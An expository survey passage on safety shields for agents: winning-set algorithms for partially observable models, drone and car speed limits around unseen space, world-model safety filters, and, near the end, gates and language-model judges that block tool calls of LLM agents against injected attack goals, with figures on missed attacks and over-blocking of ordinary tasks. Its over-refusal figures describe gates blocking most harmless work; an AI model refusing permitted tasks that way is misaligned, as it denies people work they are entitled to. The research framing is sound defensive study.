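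Adding a goal keeps the agent from getting stuck or entering a dead end. A set now counts as winning only if some policy avoids harm for certain and reaches the goal with probability 1. The algorithm therefore also deletes any set from which no path of acceptable actions leads to the goal. Every remaining set, apart from the goal itself, has at least one acceptable action, which is the first step of its path.

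The agent might still keep choosing other acceptable actions and never follow the path. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) proves that an agent choosing at random among all the acceptable actions will reach the goal with probability 1. If every remaining set has a path to the goal of at most N steps, and random choice completes such a path with probability at least p, then the chance that the agent has not arrived after k·N steps is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls towards zero as k grows. With N = 10 and p = 0.01, this bound is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.004% after 10,000. There is still no fixed time by which the agent is certain to have arrived.

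A goal can only shorten the list of winning sets. If the robot's goal is the far shore and it gets only one attempt, {home} has no path to the goal, so the algorithm deletes it. This removes the last acceptable action at {s₁, s₂}, so the algorithm deletes that set too. The designer then knows that the robot should not set out unless it will be able to see the dry path. If the robot is already on the flat, a shield with this goal allows no action, while a shield that only avoids harm would send it home.

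### How hard the computation is

The drawback of testing sets is that there are so many of them. With n states there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, which is 1,023 for 10 states and more than 10¹⁸ for 60. The algorithm can skip sets that mix states with different observations, because the agent knows what it has observed. The number of sets therefore depends on how many states look alike. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* includes a maze with 65 states and only 4 different observations, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁷ sets. A pursuit problem in the same paper has 4,232 states but only 1.1 × 10⁸ sets, because it has 2,202 different observations.

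Deciding whether a set is winning when there are both a goal and states to avoid is EXPTIME-complete. This means that an algorithm can decide it in time exponential in the size of the model, and that it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. It is proven that no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time, whereas for NP-complete problems this is only widely believed.

If the agent sees the whole state, the algorithm can delete single states instead of sets. Schmalz and Jain (2026) show in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* that this takes time proportional to the number of transitions. But the algorithm ran out of memory on their benchmarks, some of which had 80 integer variables, because there were too many unsafe states to list. Their alternative starts with a candidate policy, examines only the states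 this policy can reach, and changes the policy where it finds an unsafe state. It solved almost all the problems within a second.

Looking for one good policy also helps when states are hidden. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) argues that working through all the sets amounts to searching for an exponentially large policy, which only the worst cases need. Its algorithm instead uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for true/false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, to look for a small policy. Some of the values record which actions the policy uses after each observation, and others record which states it can reach. The conditions require that the policy reaches no harmful state and that every state it reaches has a path to the goal.

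In its basic form, this method finds only policies that depend on the latest observation alone, and these may be too simple. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* gives the example of a maze in which three cells look alike. The agent must go north from the outer two and south from the middle one, so no fixed response to the observation is right in all three. But the solver can find a policy for the cells just beyond the outer two. The method adds this policy to the model as a "shortcut" action and runs the solver again, which then finds that an agent in one of the outer cells can go north and take the shortcut.

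Each round adds winning sets to those already found, so stopping early gives a shield that is safe but blocks more actions than necessary. Stopping the deletion algorithm early would be dangerous, because its list might still contain sets that are not winning. Building up from below can also miss some winning sets, though in the experiments its results matched the full list wherever the two could be compared.

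The next table compares the SAT-based method with a standard model checker that works through the sets in compressed form, under a 15-minute time limit. All six problems are set on grids.

| Problem | Task | States | Sets | Model checker | SAT-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Leave a maze of traps, unsure of the starting square and of how far each move goes | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 6 s | 2 s |
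| Refuel | Cross the grid without running out of energy, with noisy readings of position and battery | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 219 s | 6 s |
| Rocks | Collect a valuable rock and no dangerous one | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 400 s | 19 s |
| Evade | Reach a door before a faster robot catches the agent, with a limited view | 4,232 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | over 15 min | 142 s |
| Intercept | Catch a robot before it leaves by one of two exits | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | over 15 min | 116 s |
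| Avoid | Cross the grid while keeping away from patrols of uncertain speed | 5,976 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | over 15 min | 167 s |

The SAT-based method took 745 seconds on a larger version of Avoid, with 13,021 states and 2.9 × 10¹⁷ sets. Finding a single policy that wins from the starting position took only 40 seconds.

### Checking online and splitting the model

A designer can store only the winning sets and test each action when a planner considers it, instead of working out in advance which actions to allow in every set. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) do this in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*. Their planner simulates 40,000 possible futures before every move. One version of the shield removes unsafe actions only when choosing the next move, and the other removes them throughout the simulated futures.

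The second version usually earned more, because the first still evaluates each move by futures that include unsafe actions. In a Refuel problem with 1,081 states, where reaching the target was worth 1,000 points, the second version scored 934 on average and the first scored −248. The planner without a shield averaged −199 and visited unsafe states an average of 192 times per run. The shielded planners visited none in any problem, but each result covers only ten runs. The planner represents the set of possible worlds by a sample of states, and Sheng and colleagues acknowledge, for the first version, that the sample might miss an unsafe state.

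To handle larger models, they divide the grid into rooms. They first find the winning sets for the room that contains the goal. Entering these sets then becomes the goal for the neighbouring rooms, and so on outwards. This worked for a version of Rocks with 1.2 million states, whereas the computation for the undivided model already exceeded its one-hour limit at 37,000 states. Choosing a move in the largest model took up to 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.87 without a shield.

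Checking a model in parts can block actions that a check of the whole model would allow. In one example, each move may overshoot by one square, and the robot stands just inside the second of two rooms. Moving east or south might carry it into an obstacle. It can still succeed by stepping back into the first room and trying again until an overshoot carries it past the dangerous square. The shield for the whole model allows this. The room-by-room method does not, because the starting square is winning only if the squares in the first room are, and these are winning only if the starting square is, so neither room can be certified first.

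*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) builds a separate shield for each part of the model and runs the shields together. Each shield receives the possible worlds that lie in its part, and the agent may take only the actions that all the shields allow. For an Evade problem with 10,368 states, computing the separate shields took 213 seconds, compared with 1,510 seconds for a single shield covering the whole model. For an Intercept problem with 49,235 states, the separate shields took 4,601 seconds, while the single shield exceeded the limit of 100,000 seconds.

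The paper claims an improvement of two orders of magnitude in the size of solvable problems. The sizes it lists support a smaller improvement, since 49,235 is about five times the largest model the single shield could handle, but it gives no size for the largest Evade problem. The researchers chose the divisions by hand, mostly by cutting grids into quarters.

How the designer divides the model affects safety as well as speed. Suppose one part contains s₁ and t₁, the other contains s₂ and t₂, and the goal is the far shore. At {s₁, s₂}, the first shield covers only s₁ and allows going left or waiting. The second covers only s₂ and allows going right or waiting. Waiting is the only action both allow. At {t₁, t₂}, the first shield then allows only going left and the second only going right, so the robot has no allowed action and drowns. This is the same error as at the start of this section.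 The paper's proof that the combined shield avoids harmful states does not rule out this case, because it assumes that the agent always has an allowed action. Keeping look-alike states in the same part avoids the problem.

### Learning with a shield

In a 2022 study, Carr and colleagues tested shields on reinforcement-learning agents. They used the six problems in the table above and shields built by the SAT-based method, each with a goal. They tried five learning algorithms and report most of their results for one, REINFORCE, which they trained for 5,000 episodes per problem. Most episodes lasted at most 100 steps.

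Without a shield, the agent broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 training episodes, or 63%, and it committed 1,023 violations after training. With the shield, it committed none in either phase, as the theory predicts when the model is correct. Giving the unshielded agent its set of possible worlds as an extra input did not make it safe. Such an agent still has to learn from experience which actions are harmful in those worlds.

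The shield also made learning faster in most of the problems. Rewards were rare, and an agent that begins by acting at random rarely survives long enough to earn one. In Obstacle, a random agent without a shield crashed after about 12 steps, while a random agent with one reached the exit after about 47. Because the shields took a goal into account, they also kept the agent out of harmless dead ends, where it would have learned nothing useful. In Avoid, the unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner that the patrols never reach, and scored −100 on average, when the best possible score was 991.

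Access to the set of possible worlds also helped, though less than the shield did. Without that access, even a shielded agent needed about 2,000 episodes to make progress in Obstacle. When the agent could see the whole state, it quickly learned the best policy in every problem, even without a shield, so the problems were hard mainly because of what the agent could not see.

In Evade the shield improved learning only slightly. It seldom blocked anything, and the actions it did block rarely led to a collision. A shield also doesn't steer the agent towards the goal. A random agent in Evade reached the door in only 8% of episodes with a shield and about 1% without. In Intercept, two of the five algorithms had trouble finding good policies even with a shield.

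In Refuel, the shield made performance worse when episodes were very short. The unshielded agent often reached the target in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery. The shielded agent turned back to recharge and ran out of time. It needed several attempts before its moves happened to carry it far enough, so its disadvantage shrank as episodes got longer.

Carr and colleagues also removed the shield after 1,000 episodes to see whether the agent had learned to act safely without it. When they switched it off suddenly, the agent committed 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards. It had never experienced the harm that the shield prevented, so it had to learn about some of the dangers by running into them. When they instead applied the shield with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, the agent committed 27 violations during training and 5 afterwards, and it scored about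 as well as one that kept its shield. They suggest removing a shield when it is too conservative and entering a forbidden state would be unfortunate but not critical.

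## Treating unseen areas as hazardous

Unlike the robots in the last section, a drone in an unfamiliar forest has no model that lists every state it could be in. It has only what its camera has recorded so far, and a tree could stand anywhere the camera has not covered. The worst-case check therefore forbids flying into those areas. This limits the drone's speed, lengthens its route and sometimes keeps it from reaching its goal.

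### Free, occupied and unknown space

Robots of this kind usually divide space into small cells and label each one free, occupied or unknown. A depth camera measures the distance to the nearest surface along many lines of sight. The mapping program marks the cells along each line as free and the cell at its end as occupied. A cell stays unknown if it lies behind an obstacle, outside the camera's field of view or beyond its range.

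A map with n unknown cells leaves 2ⁿ possible worlds, since each unknown cell may be free or occupied. For 100 unknown cells, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ worlds, but the robot does not have to check them one by one. A path that stays in cells known to be free is safe in every world, but one that enters an unknown cell leads to a collision in the worlds where that cell is occupied. Counting unknown cells as occupied therefore gives the same verdicts as testing each path against every world, as long as obstacles stand still and any combination of unknown cells may be occupied.

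If the robot knows more about the obstacles, the labels become an over-approximation. Suppose it knows that every obstacle is a tree trunk at least 20 cm thick, and a 10 cm wide strip of unknown cells runs between cells the camera has shown to be free. No trunk fits into the strip, but the map still marks it as blocked.

Many planners instead count unknown space as free. Khanal, Bui and colleagues (2023) write in *Guided Sampling-Based Motion Planning with Dynamics in Unknown Environments* that most algorithms for navigating under uncertainty do this, because the planner then need not work out what might lie there. The robot sets off, adds obstacles to its map as it discovers them, and plans again. Khanal and colleagues make the same assumption but favour routes that keep well clear of known obstacles, which leaves more room when a new one appears. Duong, Yip and Atanasov (2020), in *Autonomous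 Navigation in Unknown Environments with Sparse Bayesian Kernel-based Occupancy Mapping*, also plan as if unobserved regions were free. They point out that if a map stores only "free" and "occupied", the robot cannot tell a region it has observed well from one it has never seen.

The optimistic label does little harm if the robot can always stop within the distance it sees ahead, but it is dangerous in directions the sensors do not cover. *Safe Local Exploration for Replanning in Cluttered Unknown Environments for Micro-Aerial Vehicles* (Oleynikova, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) describes how a drone in a forest may plan a route straight up into the tree canopy, which is often above its camera's field of view. Indoors, the same behaviour drives the drone into the ceiling.

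Treating unseen space as occupied needs an exception for the spot where the drone starts. The drone's camera never observes that spot, so the map would place the drone inside an obstacle and rule out every movement. Oleynikova and colleagues therefore mark a small sphere around the starting position as free, ideally only slightly larger than the drone. The guarantee then holds only if the drone was placed somewhere clear.

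### The speed limit

A robot that must stay out of unseen space has to be able to stop before it gets there. Suppose it moves at speed v, takes a time t to notice an obstacle and begin braking, and then slows down at a rate b. It covers vt before it brakes and v²/(2b) while braking. If it has seen that the next d metres of its path are free, it is safe as long as

vt + v²/(2b) ≤ d.

Solving for v gives the highest safe speed, v = √(b²t² + 2bd) − bt. The table shows the result for braking at 5 m/s².

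| Clear view | Highest safe speed, reaction time 0.2 s | Highest safe speed, reaction time 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 4.6 m/s | 2.4 m/s |
| 10 m | 9.0 m/s | 6.2 m/s |
| 40 m | 19.0 m/s | 15.6 m/s |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a clear view four times as long allows only about twice the speed. The reaction time includes the time the robot needs to update its map and replan, so a slower planner lowers the allowed speed. The clear view d ends at the first unknown cell on the path, so a camera with a range of 10 m may give a clear view of only 3 m near a corner.

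The limit applies even when the area is empty. Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018), in *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, consider a robot whose stopping distance at top speed is longer than its sensor range. The fastest way to a goal across an empty plain is to accelerate to top speed and stay there, but a safe robot cannot do this. An old map of the empty plain does not help, because an obstacle might have appeared since it was made and the robot would see it too late to stop.

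### When a collision can no longer be avoided

A robot moving at 9 m/s toward unseen space 3 m away needs 8.1 m to brake, even with no reaction time. If a wall stands where the unseen space begins and the robot has no room to swerve, it will hit the wall. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, meaning the robot will collide whatever it does next.

In one of the worlds that the robot's observations leave possible, every area it has not seen is solid. Janson and colleagues point out that a safe robot must therefore never enter a state that would be an inevitable collision state in that world. This applies to robots the rule that an action must lead only to winning sets.

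Deciding whether a state is an inevitable collision state could mean trying every possible sequence of controls. The planner in the paper tries only three: braking in a straight line, braking while turning left, and braking while turning right. It accepts the state if at least one of them stops the robot inside free space and otherwise rejects it, even though another manoeuvre might have worked. This can make the robot more cautious than necessary but cannot let it into a state with no escape.

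All this assumes that a robot is safe when it stands still, which is true among trees and walls but not in the path of a moving car.

### Corners, detours and goals out of reach

The speed limit matters most at corners. Suppose a corridor 2 m wide turns left at a right angle into another of the same width, and the robot is 2 m short of the inner corner. If it keeps 0.5 m from the inner wall, it can see only 0.5 m into the new corridor along the far wall. If it keeps 1.5 m away, it can see 1.5 m. In general, the robot can see a distance of wy/x along the far wall, where w is the corridor width, x is the distance to the corner and y is the distance from the inner wall. A wider turn makes the path longer but lets the robot slow down less than a tight one.

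In simulations, Janson and colleagues' planner took wide turns although nobody had programmed it to. It compared the extra distance with the speed it could keep by seeing around the corner sooner. In one maze, a wide turn also let the vehicle see early that a passage was a dead end, so it lost little time there.

In *Map-Predictive Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, Elhafsi, Ivanovic and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict which unseen cells of a robot's map are occupied. Their planner computes a route all the way to the goal and adds a penalty for crossing a cell, proportional to 1/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the cell is occupied. The penalty at p = 0.9 is nine times the penalty at p = 0.1. The robot carries out only the part of the route that lies in observed free space, and that part must avoid inevitable collision states, so a wrong prediction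 can delay the robot but cannot cause a collision.

Predicted obstacles add a penalty to a route instead of ruling it out, because the predictions may be wrong. If the network predicts a wall across the only way to the goal, a ban would leave the robot without a route. In simulations, the robot travelled substantially faster with the predictions than with a simple method that heads for the edge of the observed area. More elaborate ways of choosing a point on that edge did about as well as the predictions, but took much longer to compute.

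Treating unseen space as hazardous also lengthens routes. Oleynikova and colleagues simulated a drone crossing a 50 m by 50 m forest from corner to corner, a straight-line distance of 70.7 m. Whenever the drone got stuck, a second planner chose an intermediate goal. In *FASTER* (2020), Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues later compared their drone planner with several such methods in ten random forests.

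| Method | Forests crossed | Mean distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate goals chosen as if unknown space were occupied | 9 of 10 | 155.8 m |
| Intermediate goals chosen as if unknown space were free | 9 of 10 | 105.3 m |
| FASTER | 10 of 10 | 77.6 m |

The first two methods differ only in how they choose intermediate goals. In both, the planner that moves the drone counts unknown space as occupied. Comparing the first two rows therefore shows how much performance the drone loses by choosing its route pessimistically.

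In smaller and denser forests, choosing goals pessimistically worked better. Oleynikova and colleagues ran 50 trials at each density in an area of 15 by 10 metres, and the optimistic choice solved the fewest cases of all the goal-finding methods. It kept sending the drone towards the same unseen gap, which the cautious planner refused to enter. Neither planner took the camera's field of view into account, so the drone might never turn to look at the gap, and the gap stayed unknown. The paper's own method chooses goals that bring the drone closer to its destination and also bring many unknown cells into view. (Moving in order to see more is the subject of a later section.)

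Sometimes the destination itself stays unknown. In a test flight through an office, the drone had to reach a point above a table. Its stereo camera works out distances by matching features between two images, and the grey tables and white projector screen had too few features to match. The air above the tables therefore stayed unknown, and the pilot took over when the drone was close to its target. In one of the forest flights, the ground rose steeply and the camera pointed slightly downwards, so the drone never saw enough open space above it to climb. As far as the paper reports, nothing blocked the drone in either flight, but it lacked the evidence it needed to go on.

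### Measuring the loss

Janson and colleagues propose measuring how much the rule reduces a robot's performance by comparing the robot with one that knows the whole map but must still obey the rule. At each moment, this benchmark robot must avoid every state that would be an inevitable collision state if everything it has not yet observed were solid. A robot that knew the map and did not have to obey the rule would be an unfair benchmark, because no safe robot without the map could match it.

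Both standards are easy to calculate for an empty plain. Suppose the robot must cover 100 m without stopping at the end, and it can reach 15 m/s, accelerate and brake at 5 m/s², and see 10 m ahead, with a reaction time of 0.2 s. With full knowledge, it needs 8.2 seconds. If it knows the map but must obey the rule, it can never exceed 9.0 m/s and needs 12.0 seconds. The rule alone adds 46% to the journey time, and a robot that does not know the map can at best match the 12.0 seconds.

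The paper proves that no safe policy can beat the benchmark and that one policy can reach it. Under that policy, the robot guesses the map, plans the best route that obeys the rule, and changes its guess only when it sees an unexpected obstacle. The robot matches the benchmark if the guess is right and loses time if it is wrong, but it stays safe either way because it never relies on the guess for safety.

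Computing the benchmark takes too long for realistic maps, and Janson and colleagues did not measure how far their planner falls short of it. They report journey times relative to a plan made with the full map and without the safety rule. These figures combine the delays caused by the rule, by not knowing the map, and by the planner's approximations.

They ran the planner in 500 random hallways, each 1.2 m wide, with a simulated vehicle that brakes at 1 m/s². The planner guessed that unseen space was empty, except that it extended visible walls by up to 12.5 cm. They compared it with an earlier planner that weighs speed against a collision probability learned from examples, in this case 50,000 hallway maps. They varied the earlier planner's caution by changing its penalty for collisions. It matched the safe planner's journey times only at a collision probability of about 5%, and became much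 slower than the safe planner as that probability approached zero.

The safe planner probably did better because it looks ahead to what the robot will see later, and the other planner does not. The experiment shows that a planner with a hard guarantee can be faster than one that accepts some risk. The guarantee itself could still slow the robot, since nobody tested a planner that accepted some risk and also looked ahead. Computing each plan took between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds, which would add to a real vehicle's reaction time.

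### An optimistic plan with a way to stop

A planner that works only in known free space has to end every plan with a stop, because it cannot plan beyond the edge of what the robot has seen. Braking at the end of the plan lowers the speed at the beginning, so the robot moves more slowly than the speed limit requires, even though it will probably have seen more and replanned long before it needs to brake.

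FASTER avoids this by keeping two plans at once. Each time it plans, it goes through these steps:

1. Plan a fast route towards the goal, counting unknown space as free.
2. Find the point H where this route first enters unknown space.
3. Find the last point R before H from which the drone can still brake in time. The test is v²/(2a) < distance from R to H, where a is the greatest deceleration, and the planner applies it separately along each horizontal axis.
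4. From R, plan a second route that stays in known free space and ends in a stop.
5. Commit to the fast route as far as R, followed by the stopping route.

The drone then flies along the fast route while the planner repeats the steps with newer images. If a new pair of routes is ready in time, the drone switches to it without braking. If the planner finds no new pair or takes too long, the drone follows the routes it has already committed to and stops. Each new plan starts a little ahead of the drone's current position to allow for planning time.

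Tordesillas and colleagues prove by induction that the drone never leaves free space. The first committed route lies entirely in space the camera has shown to be free. At each later step, the drone either keeps the old route, which is still free because nothing has moved, or accepts a new one that has passed the same test. The proof assumes an error-free map and a static world. It no longer applies if a sensor fault or deliberate deception causes an occupied cell to be marked as free.

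The committed route passes the worst-case check because it is safe in every possible world. The fast route need not pass, because the drone uses it only to decide how to fly through space it already knows.

In one simulation, a drone approached a corner at 4.8 m/s, with its goal on the other side of the wall. When it planned only in known free space, it reached 5.06 m/s on the stretch it would actually fly. With the two plans, it reached 6.02 m/s, which is 19% faster. Both methods were safe.

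A second simulation tested the drone with and without the stopping route. An obstacle stood just behind the corner, where the drone could not fully see it until the drone turned. When the drone followed only the optimistic plan, it got through all five runs with a speed limit of 4 m/s, crashed in three of five at 6 m/s, and crashed in all five at 8 m/s. With the stopping route, it did not crash at any of these speed limits. Five runs per speed limit is a small sample, but the pattern matches what the stopping-distance formula predicts.

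FASTER cut the mean time to cross a forest from 61.2 to 29.2 seconds compared with the group's previous planner, which worked only in known free space. In a simulated office, the time fell from 29.7 to 20.9 seconds, even though FASTER flew slightly further after entering a room and turning back. Not all of this gain comes from the optimistic plan, because FASTER also improved how the planner computes trajectories. In real flights among poles and cardboard boxes, the drone reached 7.8 m/s. An external motion-capture system supplied its position, so the flights did not test the method with the position errors of a drone that locates itself.

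A more recent drone called SUPER uses a similar design with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It keeps a backup path ready and optimises when to switch to it, according to Lidar News' *SUPER Micro Aerial Vehicle Uses Lidar for Real-Time Navigation*. Ren and colleagues report in *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs* (2025) that it flew at more than 20 m/s in real-world tests while avoiding thin obstacles. Compared with baseline methods, it cut the failure rate by a factor of 35.9, flew faster and needed half the planning time. Readers who need exact figures can also check the *Erratum for the Research Article "Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs"* (2025), which the journal published later that year.

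At the braking rate and reaction time used above, a robot flying at 20 m/s would need 44 m of clear view. If it could brake at 10 m/s², it would need 24 m. A backup path lets a robot fly close to the speed limit, but raising that limit requires a longer view, harder braking or a faster reaction.

### Hidden road users

For road vehicles, unseen space is also dangerous because something may come out of it. A car passing a parked van can stay on road it has seen to be clear and still hit a child who runs out from behind the van. The check must therefore assume that a road user may emerge from the edge of every hidden area at any moment, at any speed up to some limit.

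Suppose the gap between the hidden area and the car's path is s metres wide, and the hidden person can move at up to u metres per second. The person then needs at least s/u seconds to reach the car's path. If the car is far enough away when the person appears, it can stop. If it is too close to stop, it has to get past the crossing point before the person arrives. The worst moment is when the car has only just become unable to stop. Its distance is then vt + v²/(2b), and at constant speed it needs t + v/(2b) seconds to cover this. The car is safe if this time is no longer than s/u, which gives

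v ≤ 2b(s/u − t).

The next table uses the same braking rate and reaction time as before, 5 m/s² and 0.2 s.

| Fastest hidden person | Car's highest speed, gap of 1.5 m | Car's highest speed, gap of 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, 1.5 m/s | 29 km/h | 65 km/h |
| Walking fast, 2 m/s | 20 km/h | 47 km/h |
| Running, 3 m/s | 11 km/h | 29 km/h |
| Cycling, 7.5 m/s | 0 | 7 km/h |

The permitted speeds only prevent the front of the car from hitting the person, who could still run into its side. Moving the car 1.5 m further from the van more than doubles its permitted speed in every row.

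On a narrow road with a blind bend, the hidden road user may be an oncoming car. Both cars must then stop within the visible stretch. With 40 m of clear view, each has 20 m, so the highest safe speed falls from 19.0 m/s to 13.2 m/s (47 km/h). This assumes the other driver goes no faster and brakes equally hard. If the check also allows for a driver who does not brake at all, no speed is safe, because even a stationary car could be hit.

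### Using what the car saw earlier

A car that considers only its current view must assume that somebody is standing at the edge of each hidden area. If it remembers earlier views, it can often rule this out by applying the update described earlier for possible-world sets to the places where a hidden person could be.

For example, a hedge hides 12 m of pavement, and the car will pass the near end. Two seconds ago, from further up the road, the car saw that this pavement was empty. Since then, it has seen nobody enter at the near end, but somebody may have entered at the far end. At an assumed top speed of 2 m/s, that person has covered at most 4 m, so at least the last 8 m before the near end are still empty. Nobody could emerge there for another four seconds. Without the earlier view, the car would have to slow down at once.

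Six seconds after the car last saw behind the hedge, somebody could be anywhere behind it, so that view no longer helps. Even a more recent view helps only if the car was right that nobody was there then.

### Deciding what to assume

The result depends heavily on the assumed maximum speed of the hidden person, which the car's sensors cannot measure. If the limit is 2 m/s and a child runs out at 3 m/s, the set of possible worlds never included the true one, so the guarantee does not cover the accident. If the limit is 7.5 m/s, to allow for cyclists on the pavement, the car cannot pass a parked van at a distance of 1.5 m at any speed. A limit that covered everything physically possible would keep cars off most city streets.

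Somebody therefore has to decide which behaviour is reasonable to expect. This is partly a decision about values, because it weighs delay for everyone against harm to the few people who behave unusually. A manufacturer that decides alone has a commercial reason to choose a low limit, since its cars will then be faster than its competitors'. This is an argument for common rules, and the standard IEEE 2846 deals with the assumptions that safety models for automated driving make about other road users. The limits should still vary by place. It is reasonable to expect running children outside a school, but a limit suited to that street would needlessly slow traffic on a road without a pavement.

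Whoever chooses the assumptions should write them down as numbers. After an accident, investigators can then tell whether the person behaved in a way the assumptions had ruled out or the car broke its own rule. The first would require changing the assumptions, and the second would require fixing the software.

### Unfamiliar inputs to learned models

Some robots use a world model instead of a map of cells. A world model is a neural network that condenses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A second network gives each latent state a safety value, which is negative if the robot will fail whatever it does, as in an inevitable collision state. A safety filter allows the planned action if the predicted next state's value is above a threshold, and otherwise switches to a backup policy.

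Such a model is reliable only in situations similar to its training data. One response is to treat unfamiliar states as unsafe, just as a cautious drone treats unseen space as occupied. A filter called UNISafe does this by having several networks make the same prediction and measuring how much they disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter counts the state as unsafe, and the backup policy steers away from it.

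Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 recorded attempts, 1,286 of which failed. They then made its predictions worse, either by changing the length of its time steps or by giving it camera images up to four steps old.

Under these changes, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of all the filters, but it often left the task unfinished. The networks disagreed frequently, so the filter kept handing control to the backup policy, and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that the task's complexity caused the disagreement, since the arm can move in many ways and touches objects as it works. Like the drone above the office table, the arm stopped for lack of evidence, not because of an actual obstacle.

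The same filter was not cautious enough in a simpler test. A simulated car drove through a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. All the networks had learned from the same normal driving, so the disagreement between their predictions stayed low even though all of them were wrong, and the car crashed. Unfamiliarity is harder to detect than unseen space because a neural network has no record of what it has not learned, whereas a mapping program can record exactly which cells no line of sight has reached.

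Cao and Bansal's alternative measures how wrong the world model has recently been. At each step, their filter does the following:

1. It compares the state that the model predicted with the state inferred from the new camera image. The distance between them is the prediction error.
2. It uses past errors to choose a radius around the next predicted state, up to a fixed maximum.
3. It searches within this radius for the state with the lowest safety value, and calls the backup policy if that value is not above the threshold.

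The filter checks the worst case over a set of states that grows when the model makes large errors and shrinks when it predicts well. A feedback rule adjusts the set's radius, and in the experiments its target was for 20% of errors to exceed that radius. Each time an error exceeded it, the rule lowered the permitted share by 4 percentage points, which enlarged the next radius. Otherwise, the rule raised the share by 1 point. At the start, when the filter has little evidence about the model's errors, it uses the maximum radius.

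In the arm simulation without added changes, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. With the changes, it had the highest success rate. It failed more often than UNISafe but much less often than the other two filters. It also left more tasks unfinished than before, partly because the arm's normal policy had no training in resuming work after an interruption. Cao and Bansal note that a failure is worse than an unfinished task, since toppling a vase is irreversible while an arm that has stopped can try again. If failures are very serious, UNISafe's stalling may be better.

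The new filter's guarantee is weaker than a cautious drone's. It limits how often the error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. With the settings used for the arm, there is at least a 95% chance that the error is too large in no more than 0.3 + 17/T of the steps, where T is the number of steps. For a 100-step task, this bound is 47%. As with the conformal sets described earlier, the guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. The safety values also come from a network that may be wrong.

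Cao and Bansal also tested the filters on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded movements, half of which had originally failed, and counted how many failures each filter prevented. When the recording contained a sudden jerk, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures. When the camera images were ten steps old, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. UNISafe reacted too little, possibly because old images still look familiar. The replays could not show whether UNISafe would have stalled here too, because the recorded movements continued regardless of what the arm had done before.

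## Measuring what the check forbids, and accepting small risks instead

A drone that hovers short of an office table does no harm, but it does not arrive either. A count of accidents alone would rate it as perfect. To judge a check fairly, a designer needs four figures:

- the false-block rate, which is the share of safe proposed actions that the check blocks or alters
- the stuck rate, which is the share of runs in which the check at some point blocks every available action
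- the failure rate, which is the share of runs that end in harm
- the completion rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent finishes its task

### Blocking only what is unsafe

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, defines such measures for gates that allow, block or replace each tool call of a language-model agent before it takes effect. A gate is sound if the actions it lets through never break the safety policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it leaves every run that obeys the policy unchanged. Its utility loss, or false-block rate, is the probability that it alters an action, given that it complied with the policy.

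The worst-case check is sound when its premises hold, but it is rarely transparent. A gate can be both sound and transparent if it can work out exactly which actions break the policy. In Ray's example, an assistant may not pay any recipient more than a daily cap, so the gate only has to add up the payments. Another rule forbids emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. Only a fallible judge, such as another language model, can decide what counts as personal information, so the gate will block some harmless emails, miss some harmful ones, or both.

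*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related limit for guardrails that decide whether a program may run. If danger depends on what a program does, and some programs are dangerous while others are not, no algorithm can block exactly the dangerous ones. A finite blacklist always misses some dangerous programs, because there are infinitely many.

Ray also measured how many harmless requests a gate blocks when it must guarantee that it misses few attacks. Twenty-three language models scored 132 short instructions, 97 of them ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. A conformal procedure then set each model's blocking threshold. With missed attacks limited to 5%, every gate blocked all the instructions, including the ordinary tasks.

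The small sample is enough to explain this. Half of the 35 attacks, 17 or 18, were used for calibration. With 17, the cut-off would have to be the score at rank 18 × 0.95 = 17.1, rounded up to 18, but there are only 17 scores. With a 10% limit, the gate based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks but still blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks.

A false-block rate measured on a fixed list does not show how many tasks an agent will finish, because the agent may try something else after a block. Ray therefore ran an agent through 949 episodes with each of two gates and without a gate.

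| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate blocked most calls, but the agent completed about 70% as many tasks as it did without a gate. The milder gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, the milder gate stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with it. A designer therefore has to measure a gate while it is running, because records of the agent running without one don't show how it will respond to being blocked.

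### Over-refusal

A low completion rate can also mean that the agent lacks skill. To separate lack of skill from caution, *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses four versions of each task with the same tools and workflow. One is plainly harmless, one looks risky but is authorised, one looks routine but leads to a forbidden action, and one is openly harmful.

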